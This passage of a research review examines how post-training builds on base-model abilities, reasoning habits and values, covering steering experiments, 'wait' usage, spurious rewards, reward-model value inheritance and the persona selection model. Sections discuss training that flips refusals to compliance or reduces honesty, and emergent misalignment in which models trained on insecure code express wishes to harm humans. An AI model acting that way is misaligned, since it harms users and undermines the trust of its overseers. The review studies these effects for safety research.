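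For models distilled from R1, steering recovered only 11% on average. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while distillation teaches new ones. This fits the contrast Yue and colleagues found.

Control experiments support part of this. Steering with random vectors made the base model perform worse than no steering, and choosing the type of step at random cut recovery to between 20% and 28% of the gap. But the researchers trained the vectors to predict the trained model's next token, so the vectors may add some of that model's knowledge as well as bring out what the base model already knows. The low figure for distilled models could also mean that the method failed to find vectors that exist. On two sets of harder mathematics problems, steering recovered only 49% to 60% of the gap in the two largest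 reinforcement-learning pairs, so training may have taught those models more than when to use skills the base model already had.

Reinforcement learning also changed the weights in an unusually simple way. Cai and colleagues split each matrix of weight changes into components and kept only the largest, rescaled to the strength of the full change. The resulting models kept about 99% of the trained models' accuracy on average. Supervised fine-tuning and distillation needed many more components. We would expect such a simple change if training adjusts the use of existing skills, but it isn't proof, because the effect of a change depends on the whole network it acts on.

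### Can the base model's skills predict the gain?

If reinforcement learning mostly builds on what a base model can already do, measuring the base model should help predict the result. Qu proposes measuring how often the model produces a complete solution and how reliably it carries out each step in isolation. A model that does well on both should improve easily. One that knows the steps but can't combine them may need worked examples that do so, and one that lacks the steps may need more basic training first.

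Qu tested this with the string puzzles, using small models that had learned different things before they received the same reinforcement learning. The table shows their average accuracy on problems that combine both operations.

| Taught before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the first digit only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Moving the digit, plus 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
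| Both operations separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

Knowing the steps was a poor predictor of whether a model would improve. Models that could do both operations almost perfectly sometimes learned nothing, while those in the second row improved even though they failed nearly every separate test of adding three to the first digit. They could do that operation within a combined problem but not when asked for it alone, so the separate test missed a skill they had.

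Complete solutions predicted improvement better, since every model that produced even a few before training improved. Gemma, the apparent exception in the third row, had six early successes on training problems. If the test problems were equally hard, a sample of 150 attempts would contain no successes 64% of the time. A developer who wants to predict improvement should therefore test the base model on the training problems themselves, with about as many attempts as training will make.

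Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that testing steps separately improves a forecast based on complete solutions. Real mathematics also rarely divides into two known operations. Sun's puzzle model produced no complete solutions in its test, yet it learned once it received partial credit, so the forecast depends on the reward as well as the base model.

### Small edits and large changes in conduct

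In Zhang's experiment, the base model still chose about 96% of the tokens, but its answers almost doubled in length, from 3,248 tokens to 6,217. Each token it didn't choose became part of the text it continued from, so an early change could affect everything after it. Early tokens can also affect a model's conduct, since the first few words of a reply may determine whether the model refuses a request or complies.

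Suppose a model begins its reply to a certain harmful request by agreeing 5% of the time and refusing otherwise, and training raises the 5% to 95% without changing what it writes after either opening. In a 1,000-token reply, the KL divergence between the models before and after training averages less than 0.003 per token. The two models look almost identical by that average, even though training made the model usually help with a request it used to usually refuse.

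Evidence that reinforcement learning selects among existing abilities is therefore only mildly reassuring about values. Under pass@k, an ability can count as present if a model shows it once in 256 attempts, but a model holds a value only if it acts on it consistently. With 256 attempts, both models in this example would almost certainly refuse at least once and agree at least once, so by pass@k, training has added nothing. Training could likewise make a model much less honest without giving it any new ability.

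The same evidence suggests that the base model supplies much of what follows those choices. After "Alright", the base model wrote the rest of the solution by itself, using what it had learned in pretraining. If reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to begin a deceptive answer, the base model's knowledge of how people deceive could likewise supply much of the rest. These experiments tested mathematics, so applying the result to values is an inference. Researchers could test it by running Zhang's replacement method on requests for harmful help and counting how many borrowed tokens are needed to change the outcome.

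It would be difficult to find the responsible tokens by reading them. About three-quarters of the replacements in Zhang and colleagues' successful answers were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6% were conspicuous openings or signs of reflection such as "Wait". Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places did not reproduce the skill, and lowered its accuracy from 10% to 4.5%.

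## Where do reasoning habits such as self-checking come from?

Partway through reinforcement learning, R1-Zero began to stop and rethink its solutions, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment". *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of how R1 reasons, describes this moment as the emergence of an ability to reconsider text the model has already written. The model often signals this with "wait" or "alternatively". DeepSeek had given R1-Zero no worked examples to imitate, so the model seemed to have discovered the habit by itself.

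In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for self-checking in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero started from. They gave it 500 competition problems with R1-Zero's prompt, then checked its responses for signs of reflection using a keyword search and a language model. The base model already wrote "Aha! I can use this" and "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" before any reinforcement learning. Nearly all the other base models they tested also showed reflection.

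R1-Zero checked its own work more often than its base model did, so training had strengthened an existing habit. Liu and colleagues also found that this reflection did not necessarily come with higher accuracy. Checking could still be useful, since a model may check more when a problem is hard.

R1-Zero's answers also grew longer during training, and some of that growth may have come from the training algorithm, GRPO. Many people took it as a further sign that the model was learning to reflect. But GRPO divides each answer's reward or penalty by the number of tokens, which favours long wrong answers over short ones. A penalty of 1 comes to 0.002 per token for a wrong answer of 500 tokens, but only 0.0002 for one of 5,000. When Liu and colleagues removed this division and another adjustment, wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy stayed about the same.

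### Where "wait" comes from

*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) is the most thorough history of how models use the word "wait". Kou, Hou and colleagues counted how often 120 models wrote it while solving problems from MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. They treated fewer than 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens as near absence, and grouped most of the models by how developers had trained them.

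| Training | Models that write "wait" afterwards | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL, from a base without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Any later training, from a base with the word | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

The 18 zero-RL runs started from nine Qwen and Mistral base models. Their accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of them the model hardly ever wrote "wait". In one run on Qwen2.5-32B, Open-Reasoner-Zero, accuracy went from 10.8% to 91.4%, and the model wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. The starting score was low partly because the prompt didn't suit the base model. In the runs that Kou and colleagues trained themselves, the models didn't use "hmm" or "hold on" instead.

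After fine-tuning on another model's reasoning traces, models nearly always started using the word. The one exception, Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, barely used it and tended to open sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead, which suggests that models copy whatever wording their traces contain.

Olmo 3's public checkpoints provide the clearest history of these habits. The model wrote "wait" 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens at the end of pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, the stage in which the Allen Institute added thinking traces. The timing strongly suggests that the traces were responsible. But the model's MATH-500 score also rose from 0.1% to 35.7% during mid-training, so much about the model had changed besides its use of "wait". Kou and colleagues acknowledge that they can trace the word to a stage of training but not to particular documents. A stricter test would repeat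 the mid-training without the traces.

General-Reasoner, trained on Qwen3-4B-Base, was the exception among the zero-RL runs. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, while the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to correct itself. Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was latent in the base model, since Qwen3's pretraining included extra reasoning and synthetic data. Nobody outside Alibaba knows whether those data included reasoning traces.

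A long training run could still sample a habit this rare often enough to reinforce it, but training won't necessarily make a latent habit common. When Kou and colleagues trained the same base with their own GRPO recipe, the rate rose only from 0.02 to 0.03, and the General-Reasoner recipe left a larger Qwen3 base at 0.04. The outcome evidently depends on the combination of base and recipe.

### What reinforcement learning does to an existing habit

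The released version of Olmo 3 RL-Zero started from a base that wrote "wait" 4.9 times per 1,000 tokens. During training the rate rose to 17.0, then fell to 12.4 by the end. The share of uses followed by a comma dropped from 89% to 38%, and repetitions such as "Wait, wait" became almost twice as common. In Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, the rate of "wait" rose less after zero-RL, from 4.95 to 6.62.

Kou and colleagues then trained the same Olmo 3 base with their own GRPO recipe, without a KL penalty. After 400 steps, the rate had fallen to 0.81 times the base's, while the released recipe had raised it to 1.58 times the base's by the same point. In both cases the habit was already present in the base, and the recipe determined whether it became more frequent.

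They also tried to teach the habit by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which did not use the word "Wait", on 512 correct solutions with sentences that began with it. The model then wrote "Wait" 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the word did not appear in three million tokens.

Almost half of the fine-tuned model's answers had hit the length limit and earned no reward, so training might have removed "wait" by favouring short answers. But the word also disappeared when the researchers raised the limit from 3,072 tokens to 8,192. When the planted sentences instead began with "Next,", a word unrelated to checking, only 12% of its uses remained after training. Training therefore seems to have removed most of the planted style, whatever the word meant. A habit that light fine-tuning has just added may be much less durable than one from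 mid-training, although these experiments used different base models.

### Why Qwen improved and Llama stalled

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning habits help a model learn, which word counts can't show. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Players need little mathematical knowledge, but it helps to try things and notice when they fail.

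They gave Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini look for four habits in the models' answers:

- verification, or checking a result
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that isn't working
- setting subgoals
- backward chaining, or working back from the target

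Before training, Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama did, even when the Llama model had 70 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't produce them.

Since the two base models differ in many other ways, Gandhi and colleagues then changed Llama's habits without changing its architecture. They briefly fine-tuned it on Countdown solutions by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed chosen habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. This time, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. When the fine-tuning had taught Llama all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification, which suit the game, and weakened the other two.

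Two controls make the result more convincing. Fine-tuning on blank reasoning, or on placeholder text as long as the real solutions, left Llama at 30% to 35%, so longer output did not explain the improvement. When every example showed the habits but ended in a wrong answer, Llama did as well as with correct examples. It apparently learned a way of searching from the examples, then learned to search successfully through reinforcement learning.

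Examples of Countdown might only help with Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried to instil the habits through pretraining. They sorted mathematical web pages into those that showed the habits and those that didn't, then had a larger Qwen model rewrite each page as a question, some reasoning and an answer. They trained one copy of Llama further on 8.3 million tokens from the first set, and another on the same amount from the second. After reinforcement learning, the copy trained on pages with the habits performed about as well as the smaller Qwen model, while the other improved little. The larger Qwen model had rewritten both sets, so its general style can't explain the difference.

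This is very little text compared with what pretraining uses, but it changed what reinforcement learning could achieve. Liu and colleagues similarly found that the same Llama model gained very little from reinforcement learning on mathematics until they had trained it further on mathematical text. Their text added knowledge as well as habits, so Gandhi's experiment is better evidence that habits matter. A lack of these habits may also help explain why Llama gained so little from Absolute Zero.

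Gandhi and colleagues conclude that a model may need certain habits to benefit from longer reasoning. This is reasonable for Countdown, which practically requires trial and error. That doesn't mean a model must express these habits in particular words, as the 17 zero-RL runs without "wait" show.

### Rewards that ignore the right answer

If a base model already has a useful habit, training might bring it out even when the reward is unrelated to correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, with GRPO and five different rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

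| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that had been the base model's most common | 24.1 |
| Chance, with each answer rewarded half the time | 21.4 |
| Any answer placed in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain that rewards for correct answers did. But they did not work on other model families. OLMo 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, improved significantly only when it was rewarded for correct answers. Llama models stayed about the same or got worse when rewards were random or given for wrong answers.

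Shao and colleagues traced much of Qwen's gain to its habit of writing a Python program and predicting the output, although it could not run code. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers, and 60.9% of those answers were right, compared with 28.0% of answers without code. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for answers without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall score.) After training with random rewards, the model used code in 95.6% of its answers. If both kinds of answer had stayed as accurate as before, this shift alone would have raised the score by about 10 points, nearly half the gain.

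The researchers also induced the habit directly by making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. Forcing "Alright" similarly helped the base model in Zhang's experiment. The same Python opening lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. It also hurt the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which used code in 92% of its answers but did better without it. Almost all of that model's gain from training came from switching to answers without code.

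Code did not explain all of the gains, however. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only answers that contained no Python, the reward for boxed answers stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the reward for wrong answers still produced its full gain on MATH-500 and part of its gain on harder tests. Rewarding wrong answers may help because many are close to the right ones, so the reasoning behind them is largely sound.

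Shao and colleagues attribute the consistent effect of random rewards to clipping, a rule that limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability. Without clipping, pushes up and down should cancel out, because GRPO subtracts the average reward. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) work through an example with a 20% limit in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. If a token's probability starts at 0.5, upward pushes stop above 0.6 and downward pushes stop below 0.4, so the limits roughly balance. If it starts at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit applies and the token becomes more likely on average. Clipping therefore favours tokens that were already likely under the base model.

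When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably improved accuracy, which rose in some runs and fell in others, apparently by chance.

### Had Qwen already seen the test?

Wu and colleagues suggest instead that Qwen had memorised the test. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen did not reproduce the rest of any LiveMathBench problem, and these problems came out after Qwen2.5.

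Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions, which no model could have memorised, and trained Qwen on them. Correct rewards improved it steadily, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. With correct rewards, Qwen also exceeded the best of 16 attempts by its starting model, but Llama did not. They conclude that random rewards had helped Qwen elsewhere only by helping it retrieve memorised answers.

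The evidence that MATH-500 was in Qwen's training data is very strong, but the case that memory explains the gains is weaker, because long arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in other ways. The code habit might also fail on a ten-step sum, since writing a program may give little help to a model that can't run it. The two explanations may also overlap. Some of Qwen's solutions to the truncated problems contained Python, so it may have learned the code habit and the answers from the same documents.

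Results on newer competition problems fit either account. Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, which Qwen could not have seen. The other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Training with random rewards may have mainly undone the damage from an unsuitable prompt. Shao and colleagues measured the starting score of 49.4% with Qwen's official prompt. When Liu and colleagues gave the same model the bare question, it scored 69.0%, barely below the 70.8% it reached after training with random rewards. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues reported that irrelevant text in the prompt improved Qwen's score by 19.4%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, for comparing trained models with starting scores that were too low.

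Other researchers think memory doesn't fully explain the effect. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards can help in uncontaminated settings too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo 2 checkpoints with random rewards and found that one changed more than another even when both learned from identical answers. When it replaced the questions with random tokens, the results depended sharply on whether the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. A prompt can evidently bring out a habit that random updates then happen to reinforce. The review *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) still considers the cause unsettled, partly because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

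The disagreement over whether Qwen answered correctly by using a method or by remembering solutions does not matter much for the question of inheritance. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so either one must have come from Qwen's earlier training.

The dispute matters much more for research methods. Many RLVR experiments used only Qwen, and the improvements they found may come mostly from Qwen's pretraining. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including a run with random rewards for comparison. If a proposed reward does no better than random rewards on the same base model, the improvement is not evidence that the reward works.

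### A word and the behaviour it names

A model can check its work without writing "wait". Late in training on Countdown, Gandhi's Qwen model stopped writing remarks such as "which is too high" and just tried combinations until it found the right one. A keyword count would have shown a drop in checking, although the model was still testing each combination.

A model can also write "wait" when nothing is wrong. To measure how well the word tracks real mistakes, Kou and colleagues gave Olmo 3 the beginning of a correct solution and a copy with one arithmetic error inserted. They recorded whether the model wrote "wait" within its next two sentences.

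| Model | After an error | After correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After RL-Zero training | 73.7% | 25.4% |

A standard measure of sensitivity in psychology, d′, compares the two rates after converting each to standard deviations:

d′ = z(rate after errors) − z(rate after correct work).

The measure rose from 0.77 to 1.29, so training had made the word "wait" a better signal of errors. Kou and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that the word would lose its meaning as it became more common. But most uses may still be false alarms, because correct steps are much more common than incorrect ones. If one step in ten contains an error, the share of "waits" that follow an incorrect step rises only from about 21% to 24%. The test also covers only arithmetic slips, which are easier to insert than a flawed approach.

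Using a language model to judge the behaviour doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kou and colleagues had experts label 60 sentences from the Olmo 3 base and the trained model, without telling them which model each came from. By the experts' labels, the share of sentences that revised earlier work rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. One AI judge's labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, while another's roughly matched the experts'. Sixty sentences are too few for precise estimates, but a researcher relying on the first judge would have wrongly concluded that training made revision less common.

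Researchers who study values face the same difficulty. A model may write more about honesty after training without becoming more honest, or stop writing about it and remain just as honest. To test honesty the way an inserted error tests self-checking, researchers could give the model a task in which it could gain by deceiving someone, and a nearly identical task in which it would gain nothing by doing so.

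## Which values carry over from pretraining?

Developers build a reward model by training a language model, usually one already fine-tuned to follow instructions, to score preferred answers above rejected ones. Another model then learns from those scores. A reward model is supposed to represent the preferences in its training data, so two reward models trained on the same data should give similar scores. If their scores differ consistently depending on which language model they were built from, they probably inherited the difference from those language models.

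Christian and colleagues looked for such differences in ten leading models from RewardBench, a public ranking of reward models. Six were built on Meta's Llama 3 family and four on Google's Gemma 2.

### One-word answers

To find the answer a reward model scores highest, Christian and colleagues ask for a single word, because there are too many longer answers to try. They pose a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and record the score for each token in the vocabulary as the answer. In an earlier study with this method, a Gemma-based reward model scored variants of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

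To test for a wider pattern, they used word lists that psychologists compiled to study human writing. Agency words concern individual goals, such as "success", "skills" and "capability". Communion words concern relationships, such as "love" and "friends". Scoring each token takes a separate run of the model, so for the main comparison they scored only words on the lists. They used 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

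When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing. The reversal matters because a model that merely gave certain words high scores would rank them highly in both cases.

The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, so the group averages were about two-fifths of a standard deviation apart. The groups overlap a good deal: if the results followed bell curves, a random result from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time. Even for the Llama-based models, the ten highest-scoring tokens included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

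Results were less consistent for lists of words about five moral concerns. When asked about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the models were asked about the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may have more to do with the words themselves than with any preference for what they describe.

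Model size could also have contributed, because three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and no Llama-based model had more than 8 billion.

### Tracing the difference to pretraining

If reward models inherit this difference, the language models they come from should show it too. Christian and colleagues gave the same prompts to two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, and recorded the probabilities they assigned to 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists. The instruction-tuned versions differed in the same way as the reward models, and so did the pretrained versions. Some of the difference was therefore present before Meta or Google fine-tuned the models. What caused it during pretraining is unknown, because the two models differ in training text, architecture and much else.

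The formula for the KL-penalised optimum offers another way to compare two models. In reverse, it gives the reward that would turn model 1 into model 2:

r(y) = β log(p₂(y)/p₁(y)) + constant,

where β is the penalty weight and p₁(y) and p₂(y) are the two models' probabilities for answer y. The formula works even if neither model descends from the other. The log-ratio then acts as an implicit reward model, and its highest and lowest scores show what separates the two.

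The raw ratio has a practical flaw. If a nonsense token has a probability of one in a trillion under model 1 and one in a billion under model 2, its log-ratio is 6.9. A word that goes from 20% to 60% gets only 1.1, although that is a change users would notice. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

score(y) = ½(p₁(y) + p₂(y)) × log(p₂(y)/p₁(y)).

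The common word now scores 0.44, and the nonsense token scores almost zero. As a check, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, including "obedience" and "hierarchy". All ten words ranked highest when the prompt used the same format as in that training.

They then applied the score to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the "greatest thing ever" question. "Freedom" scored highest of 85,517 tokens, making it the most distinctive of Llama. "Love" came second from the bottom, just above a formatting symbol. This is stronger evidence than the word lists alone, because the calculation didn't single out agency or communion. "Freedom" also outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters with Gemma 2 models from 2 to 27 billion, and the gap generally grew with model size. But all these models were instruction-tuned,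 so the companies' fine-tuning may account for some of that growth.

### How much preference data narrows the gap

Christian and colleagues next trained their own reward models on different bases with identical data and settings. Each training example contained two answers, one marked as better, and training raised the modelled probability that the better one wins:

P(better answer wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_better − r_worse))).

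Only the difference between the two scores matters. If few pairs compare freedom with love, training has little direct effect on how the model ranks the two values.

In a run on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four checkpoints and then levelled off. The models moved towards each other. The Gemma-based one raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based one raised scores for "marriages" and "families".

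In runs on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, the difference between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models faded only at around 100,000. A reward model based on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from both after the largest run. Another developer's Llama-based and Gemma-based models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training included a term that preserves the original model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its preferences as well.

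These runs started from instruction-tuned models, so by themselves they show inheritance from those models rather than from pretraining. They also trained only a small set of added weights, and training all the weights might have erased more of the difference.

Christian and colleagues did not train a chat model with these reward models, so they infer the effect on users rather than measure it. They cite concurrent work by Sonia Murthy and others, who followed language models through training on human feedback. In that work, too, differences between base models were largest at the start, then narrowed but did not disappear.

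### Stances set by fine-tuning

Results for chat models seem at first to show the opposite. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's stance on public issues depends mostly on the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

The researchers define a model's value on a topic as the average probabilities that its answers support it, oppose it or stay neutral. Their test has 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, adapted from prompts that people in 75 countries had written for chatbots. The model answers each question five times in its own words, and GPT-4o classifies the answers. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92% of them.

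Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's probability of answering neutrally by 38 percentage points, and the model reached about that level after only 9% of the training steps. Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by 1 point and of a supportive one by 15. The models were copying their examples, since 72.3% of the WildChat answers related to the test topics were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Developers use both collections to teach models to follow instructions, so they can instil these stances without meaning to.

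The next stage was preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between answers. Bhatia and colleagues tried three methods. PPO uses a reward model and a KL penalty. DPO learns directly from the comparisons but still measures change relative to the starting model, while SimPO doesn't use the starting model as a reference. The table shows the percentage-point change in the probability of a supportive answer after training with each method on a standard dataset.

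| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes from this stage as minimal, but that understates the effect on climate change, where SimPO's 27 points are well above the 15 that Alpaca added on immigration. DPO's small figures are also slightly misleading, because it reduced neutral answers by 10 to 13 points on every topic, and on immigration and climate change nearly all of those points went to opposition.

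Still, most stances moved less than they had in fine-tuning, and the researchers suspected that the data was the reason. The two answers in a standard comparison usually differ in tone or length but rarely in stance. So they wrote a new dataset with one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, and marked the supporting answer as better. With this data, DPO raised the small Llama's support for immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15, while PPO left it unchanged. The KL penalty at least partly explains PPO's result, since a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts.

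This may also explain why the reward models' preferences persisted. If the training comparisons rarely involved a choice between freedom and love, they would leave most of the inherited ranking in place. A dataset built around that choice might reverse the ranking quickly.

Bhatia and colleagues chose not to study pretraining, so their results don't show how much of a chat model's stances comes from its base model and how much from fine-tuning. But fine-tuning on WildChat moved both Llama and Qwen models towards neutrality on immigration, which suggests that a base model's stance on such an issue is easy to overwrite.

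### Five training paths

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the opinions in the training data more tightly. They took American survey questions on which two groups' most common answers differ, such as those of Democrats and Republicans, and built 11 training sets in which one group's answers made up anything from 0% to 100%. They then trained three base models along five paths:

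- SFT alone
- SFT, then DPO
- SFT, then GRPO
- SFT, then DPO, then GRPO
- SFT, then GRPO, then DPO

A model's agreement score with group 1 is n₁/(n₁ + n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which it gives group 1's and group 2's answers. A score of 0.5 means it agrees with each group equally often. The models' answers leaned further toward the majority view than their training data did. Llama-3.1-8B had a Democratic agreement score of 0.72 after SFT on a set with 60% Democratic answers, and 0.26 after SFT on a set with 40%. The size of this effect depended more on the training path than on the base model, and it was smallest for paths ending in GRPO.

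The methods also differed in how well they could remove an existing preference. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced set brought every model back to about 0.5, however partisan it had been. DPO on a balanced set left models close to where they had started, and strongly partisan models needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach balance. Some training sequences that included GRPO couldn't restore balance with any mixture of answers.

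GRPO's difficulty is probably a case of the exploration limit. Liu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question. If a model chooses the Democratic answer 99% of the time, all eight samples will match in 92% of batches, and those batches give GRPO no training signal.

The study can't show what the base models preferred. Before any further training, each picked the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions, regardless of its content, so Liu and colleagues did not treat those answers as preferences. They also repeated the experiment with instruction-tuned models. After SFT, agreement scores for models trained from the base and instruction-tuned versions differed by only 0.02 on average. The starting point mattered more when training included DPO or GRPO, perhaps because those methods preserved more of the instruction-tuned models' earlier preferences.

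Preferences also passed from one model to another through answers to unrelated tasks. Liu and colleagues trained small models on partisan models' answers to ordinary tasks, including school math word problems. The partisan models' agreement scores were 63 points apart on average, and the models trained on their answers ended up 1.5 to 5.6 points apart in the same direction. The effect is small, but math solutions written by another AI system, like those in Olmo 3's mid-training, could therefore bring some of that system's preferences into a base model.

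### Persona selection

These results suggest that pretraining gives a model lasting preferences, yet a modest amount of fine-tuning can change its stance. One theory accounts for both. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic argue that a base model learns to imitate many characters, because predicting text requires modelling the people in it and the people who wrote it. Later training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. They credit the idea to earlier writers and are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour it explains.

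According to this theory, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Suppose the Assistant starts with a 90% probability of being a careful programmer, 9% of being a careless one and 1% of being a malicious one, and that these programmers add an unrequested security flaw in 1%, 20% and 50% of tasks respectively. After one example with such a flaw, Bayes' rule changes the probabilities to 28%, 56% and 16%. The malicious programmer is now about 16 times as likely as before, which makes the rest of that character's behaviour more likely too.

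This would explain some puzzling results. Models trained to write insecure code have expressed a desire to harm humans, and a model trained to use archaic bird names said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. When the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, the wider misbehaviour does not appear, presumably because a harmless character would also comply with such a request.

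Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from models' internal activity. Researchers found a pattern in GPT-4o that strongly controls this kind of misbehaviour and also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Another group found a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction was already present in the pretrained versions of the models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people.

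In a comment on *The Persona Selection Model* on the forum LessWrong, one critic objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as well. The critic argued that most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so the theory would also have seemed right if the trained models had stayed harmless. A co-author replied that the relevant test is whether malicious behaviour becomes more common than it was before training, and that the flaws in the data were too blatant to look like ordinary carelessness.

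The invented example supports both sides. Carelessness remains the most likely explanation, as the critic expected, but malice becomes much more likely than before. The theory can therefore predict the direction of the change, but predicting its size would require measuring the model's initial probabilities. The critic admitted that the bird names were harder to explain away.

Another commenter cited *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which long reinforcement learning distorts the assistant's character until it is unrecognisable. Marks and colleagues take this possibility seriously, noting that game-playing networks trained from random weights pursue goals without drawing on any human characters. They expect much more post-training to create more room for goals that belong to no character. But they had not noticed the theory becoming less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded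 reinforcement learning.

In one of their own tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a preference that its base model did not. They gave Claude a passage in which a user offers two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them. In one version, heads meant a dice problem and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The passage stopped just before the result, and Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, Claude tended to favour the result that led to the task it preferred, while the base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%. Pretraining had no doubt taught the model what poisoning is and that people condemn it, but that knowledge affected its predictions of the coin flip only after later training.

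Later training also adds new internal features. Marks and colleagues cite one comparison in which fewer than 1% of a fine-tuned model's features were absent from its base model. Such new features often concern refusals or questions about the model's emotions, so even a small fraction could matter a great deal for values.

### From chat models to self-taught reasoners

None of these studies measured a model's values before and after zero-RL. Some of their results apply to self-taught reasoners more readily than others.

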